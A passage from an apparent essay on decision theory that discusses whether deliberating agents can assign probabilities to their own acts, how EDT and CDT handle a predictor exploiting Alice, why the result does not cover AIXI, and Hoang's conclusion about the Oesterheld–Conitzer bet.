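Some philosophers would reject the set-up because they think people can't assign probabilities to their own acts while deciding between them. Slezak quotes Isaac Levi's slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction." If Levi is right, the predictor has no credences to use against Alice. But then we also can't use EDT or CDT to work out how her view of the options should change as she becomes surer of which act she will choose, as we do in Death in Damascus.

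The theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because the model assumes that the reward for an act never depends on how likely the agent thought the act was. Hoang considers this assumption unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world, since others could study the agent and use what they learn.

He concludes that no method of deciding can guarantee that an agent makes the choice that looks best to the agent, so failing to make that choice in a problem like Alice's isn't an objection to any particular theory. The buyer who follows CDT in Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet can't use this defense, because a follower of EDT who knows the same rules declines the bet and keeps the dollar.
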